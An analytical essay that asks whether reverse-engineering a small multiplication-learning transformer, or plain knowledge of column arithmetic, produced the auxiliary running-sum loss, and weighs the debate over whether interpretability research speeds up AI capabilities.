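The loss doesn't use the attention tree, the Minkowski sums or the Fourier code. But the network trained with it learned a tree similar to the ICoT network's, although no part of the loss required it to pair digits. This suggests that the tree is a natural way for a network of this design to multiply, and it is some evidence that the researchers interpreted the ICoT network correctly. The comparison relies on attention maps, so it has the same limits as those maps.

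### What someone who knew only long multiplication could have done

By 2025, researchers had good reasons to try an intermediate target even without looking inside a network. Deng, Choi and Shieber had shown that written steps in training make multiplication learnable even if the finished model doesn't write them. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* had proved the value of intermediate labels for parity. Recording the loss for each answer digit, which requires only the network's outputs, shows that the middle digits are the problem. A researcher could then ask which number a person needs to write those digits, and the column arithmetic gives ĉ_k.

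Placing a training target inside a network was not new either. The 2023 version of ICoT trained an emulator to predict a teacher model's hidden states, and this didn't require anyone to know what those states meant.

A model's output can sometimes reveal which step failed. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, the models' written steps showed, without any probe, that most failures came from the final sum. But the networks in the 2025 study write no steps, so a wrong middle digit could come from a missing product, a bad sum or a failure to extract the last digit.

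### What the comparison of the two networks added

Looking inside the network helps most in locating the fault. The probe's error was much larger in the failing network, which pointed to a fault before the final step, and knowing how long multiplication works could not have shown that. If the probe had read ĉ_k equally well from both networks, the fault would probably have been in the final step, such as turning 49 into 9. Training the network to predict 49 would then have been pointless, and a better target might have been whether ĉ_k is even or odd, or its remainder after division by 5.

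The comparison also made ĉ_k a more credible choice. Someone following the method taught in school might well have picked the row totals, since they appear in the written steps that had already worked. ĉ_k does not appear in those steps, but finding it in the successful network showed that a network of this size could represent it.

A two-layer network is cheap to train, so a researcher could have done without this guidance and tried the row totals, column sums, carries and running sums in turn. Ruling out three of those four candidates in advance would be much more valuable for a model that costs millions of dollars to train.

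The fix also tested the explanation. If the missing running sum was the obstacle, supplying it during training should have helped, but it could have failed to. Orgad and colleagues argue for this kind of test, reasoning that a finding is more likely to reflect how a model works if people can act on it successfully. But the loss would also succeed if the network only needed some reward for partial progress, as the results with easier problems suggest. So its success supports the general diagnosis but doesn't confirm that distance is the cause or that the network multiplies exactly as the tree depicts.

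It is most reasonable to credit arithmetic with the target and the probe with the best evidence that the failing network lacked it. The more elaborate reverse-engineering played no visible part in the fix. Under Orgad and colleagues' test, the claim that reverse-engineering led to the fix remains unproven, because someone could plausibly have tried the same loss without it.

The answer also depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. By that definition, comparing the losses of individual answer digits qualifies, and the fix clearly came from interpretability. There is much less support for the narrower claim that reverse-engineering a mechanism led to the fix.

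### An experiment that could settle the question

The simplest experiment would be to train the two-layer network on several targets chosen without examining a trained network's internals, such as the column sums or the digits of the row totals. If these worked as well as ĉ_k, the probe would have been unnecessary for finding a fix. If only ĉ_k worked, the choice of target would matter, but this still wouldn't show that choosing it required reverse-engineering, because ĉ_k can also be derived from the arithmetic.

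A fairer test would give two teams of researchers a new task that standard training fails to teach. Both teams would get a description of the task and the loss for each output, but only one would also get probes and attention maps from a network that had learned the task. Before training began, each team would commit to a list of targets and where in the network to attach them. Every target would get the same amount of training and number of random seeds. The difference between the teams' results would measure how much the reverse-engineering helped.

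Multiplication is a poor task for this test, even with people who have never heard of the 2025 study, because textbooks already explain its intermediate steps. A task with no known procedure would be more informative. Nobody could write out the steps that ICoT needs, so the successful network would have to come from something else, such as more data or a lucky random seed.

Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability-based methods with ordinary alternatives and to check that the methods work across seeds and settings. The auxiliary loss easily beats standard training, but the 2025 paper doesn't show that the loss is better than other remedies, such as ICoT or the padded and reversed format of Shen and colleagues.

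### Whether interpretability research makes models more capable

Whether the fix came from the reverse-engineering also matters for a debate about AI safety. Many people support interpretability research because they hope it will reveal dangerous behavior in AI systems. But if understanding a model also makes it easier to build a stronger one, the research could speed up AI development.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) described three ways interpretability research could lead to better models. It could produce one directly, give other researchers an idea for one, or provide tools that speed up their experiments. They found few gains so far, but warned that this might only reflect how immature the field was. They expected tools that are more useful for safety to be more useful for capabilities too. They therefore recommended that researchers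 share risky findings with a small trusted group first and publish the rest widely.

Commenters on *should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* disagreed about whether publishing it is dangerous. One wrote that the case for it being especially dangerous "isn't borne out empirically" and that so few people work on interpretability that publishing helps safety overall. Another replied that current methods are harmless only because they reveal so little, and that understanding networks and improving them are "all one tech tree". Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also lists helping to advance capabilities among the possible harms.

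Other researchers welcome the gains. Potts urges the field to improve more models and rely less on AI safety to justify its work. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats better capabilities as a goal alongside alignment and efficiency. Orgad and colleagues value both safety and performance, but acknowledge that some researchers see performance gains as a dual-use problem. Researchers therefore disagree about whether such gains are desirable as well as whether they are large.

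The multiplication study fits the first of Hobbhahn and Chan's routes, since the researchers who analyzed the network also produced the better training method. But the finding most relevant to the loss came from a probe. Hobbhahn and Chan consider probing one of the less risky techniques because it seldom has major consequences, and they worry more about fundamental insights that could change how people design or train networks. A loss that requires the correct running sum for every column of a multiplication problem is too specific to be that kind of insight, though a general method for teaching long-range dependencies might qualify.

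### Two cases with wider effects

The best-known comparison begins with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022 after studying the internal workings of transformers. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Ms. Okafor", an induction head can help the model follow a later "Ms." with "Okafor".

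*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, traces the influence of induction heads on H3, a language-model architecture from December 2022. H3 is a state-space model, a type that passes along a summary of the text so far and can handle long texts with less computation than attention. Its designers sketched how a two-layer attention model could look up a stored item, and credited the induction-head paper for the construction. The paper on Hyena, a later architecture built on H3, thanks several groups for inspiring work on how transformers function, including Nanda and colleagues for their study of modular addition. An acknowledgment is weak evidence, though, that the work changed the design. Orgad and colleagues trace the selective updates in Mamba, another architecture, to the same discovery that state-space models lacked a mechanism transformers had.

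In the induction-head work, researchers found the missing mechanism by studying trained networks, and it applied to language in general, whereas the quantity missing in multiplication was already in the arithmetic and applied to one task. Even so, the practical effect of the induction-head work is disputed. The forum poster doubted that H3 or Hyena would become the leading architecture, and a commenter knew of no interpretability-inspired gain that had lasted in state-of-the-art models. Their discussion concerned those earlier architectures and may be out of date, because some developers have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

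Potts gives an older example from image recognition. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to visualize what each layer of an image classifier responds to. They used it to find flaws in the early layers of the leading network, which they corrected by using smaller filters spaced more closely together. The new design beat the previous best results on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. This is a clearer case of analysis leading to improvement than the multiplication loss, because no one could have worked out which filters to change from the known facts about photographs.

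Potts also responds to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems with built-in human knowledge. Potts argues that interpretability can lead to general improvements, such as better ways for transformers to represent position. The multiplication loss is closer to the kind of method Sutton warned about, because a person has to specify the intermediate result.

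### The size of the gain, funding and adoption

Calculators already multiply exactly, models can write out the steps, and ICoT had already trained networks to answer directly. The auxiliary loss adds a simpler way to train a small network on one task. That is too narrow to support the University of Chicago article's broader claim that the right inductive biases are key to "pushing AI capabilities forward".

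Using the loss in a large language model would also take more than adding a term to the training objective. Satariyan and colleagues cite earlier findings that pretrained models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each suited to a certain range of inputs, and have no dedicated mechanism for carries. A running-sum target might therefore have to replace the model's existing method, rather than complete a procedure it already follows. For most users, having the model call a calculator would be easier.

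Some of the funding came from funders concerned with AI safety. Lee, Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI, part of a program for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and support from the Open Philanthropy Project, the Effective Ventures Foundation and Effektiv Spenden Schweiz. Bai and Tan acknowledge grants from the US National Science Foundation, and Deng acknowledges Canadian research funding. Wattenberg and Viégas are also affiliated with Google DeepMind but, according to the paper, did the work entirely at Harvard. Money meant for safety therefore helped pay for a study that improved a model's performance, but the improvement is too narrow to be much of an argument against funding such research.

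No AI developer appears to have publicly reported adopting the loss, even though the researchers released their code. The grant and the Google affiliation don't show that either company uses the method. Companies disclose few details of how they train their models, so some could be using the loss privately, but it offers them little benefit beyond what a calculator already provides.
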